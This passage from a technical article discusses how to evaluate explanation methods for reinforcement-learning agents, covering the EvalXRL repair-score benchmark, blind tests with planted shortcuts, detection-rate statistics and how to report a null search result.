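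Another 2026 benchmark, Pando, gave a similar result. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of the internal tools Pando tested did no better than ordinary prompting with the same budget. Both benchmarks concern language models, so neither shows how useful internal tools would be for an agent that plays from images and can't answer questions.

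### Scoring explanations by the repairs they make possible

Rachum and colleagues propose a benchmark for reinforcement-learning agents called EvalXRL. A language model that writes code receives a broken agent, an explanation method and the means to retrain the agent. The benchmark then measures how well the repaired agent performs:

repair score = (P_repaired − P_broken) / (P_healthy − P_broken)

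Here P is the agent's performance at its task, and the score is limited to the range from 0 to 1. Suppose P is 20 for a broken agent and 100 for a healthy one. If a language model uses saliency maps to repair the broken agent and raises P to 68, the score is 48/80, or 0.6. If the same model raises P to 52 without any explanation, the score is 0.4, so the maps account for the difference of 0.2. In another comparison, the language model gets a plain description of the fault, which indicates how much of the difficulty lies in the repair itself.

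The August 2026 paper presents a design and three hypotheses but no results. One hypothesis is that at least one explanation method will make repairs worse by drawing attention to a real symptom that isn't the cause. The honesty edit in AuditBench makes this plausible.

The proposed faults include a cooling system trained on summer weather and used in winter, and a temperature sensor that reads 5°C too high. To test for incidental reliance, the benchmark would have to change its scoring to measure performance where the shortcut fails, as in the version of Pong where the opponent's paddle freezes. In its usual environment, an agent with a shortcut can perform as well as a healthy one, which would make the fraction's denominator zero.

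### A blind test

Planted shortcuts are a fairer test if a colleague of the examiner plants them. The colleague should use several kinds of cue, including faint ones and combinations of features, and leave some agents without a planted shortcut. The examiner shouldn't know how many agents have one or what kinds to expect. Before scoring the examiner's answers, the colleague should change each cue and confirm which agents rely on it.

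The test needs a fair number of agents. If a method finds 4 of 10 planted shortcuts, the 95% interval for its detection rate runs from about 17% to 69%. If it finds 40 of 100, the interval narrows to between about 31% and 50%.

Known cases of unplanned reliance can also be used to test a search method. Nobody planted the Pong agents' dependence on the opponent's paddle, so someone who has never heard of it could search those agents with a new method. The results would still be somewhat optimistic, because known cases include only faults that someone has already found.

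### Reporting that nothing was found

A report of a clean result should let the reader work out how much it lowers the chance of a reliance. It should state:

- which trained agent the examiner searched, including its version and random seed
- which situations she searched, how she chose them and how many separate episodes they came from
- which methods she used, and which kinds of feature those methods can't reveal
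- which suspicions came up, how she tested them and the smallest effect each test could have detected
- the method's detection and false-alarm rates, with their uncertainty, and whether the people in those trials knew what to look for
- how likely she thought a reliance was before the search, and why

For example, an examiner might report that she measured the background in 300 reconstructions from 60 episodes of a Beamrider agent and found nothing that stayed fixed without good reason. In a blind test, her method had found 12 of 20 planted background cues and wrongly flagged 3 of 20 clean agents. If she had started with a 10% chance that the agent relied on a fixed background feature, these invented results would lower it to about 5%. They would not change her estimate of the chance that the agent relies on how fast the gridlines move, because nobody had tested the method on cues that involve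 motion.
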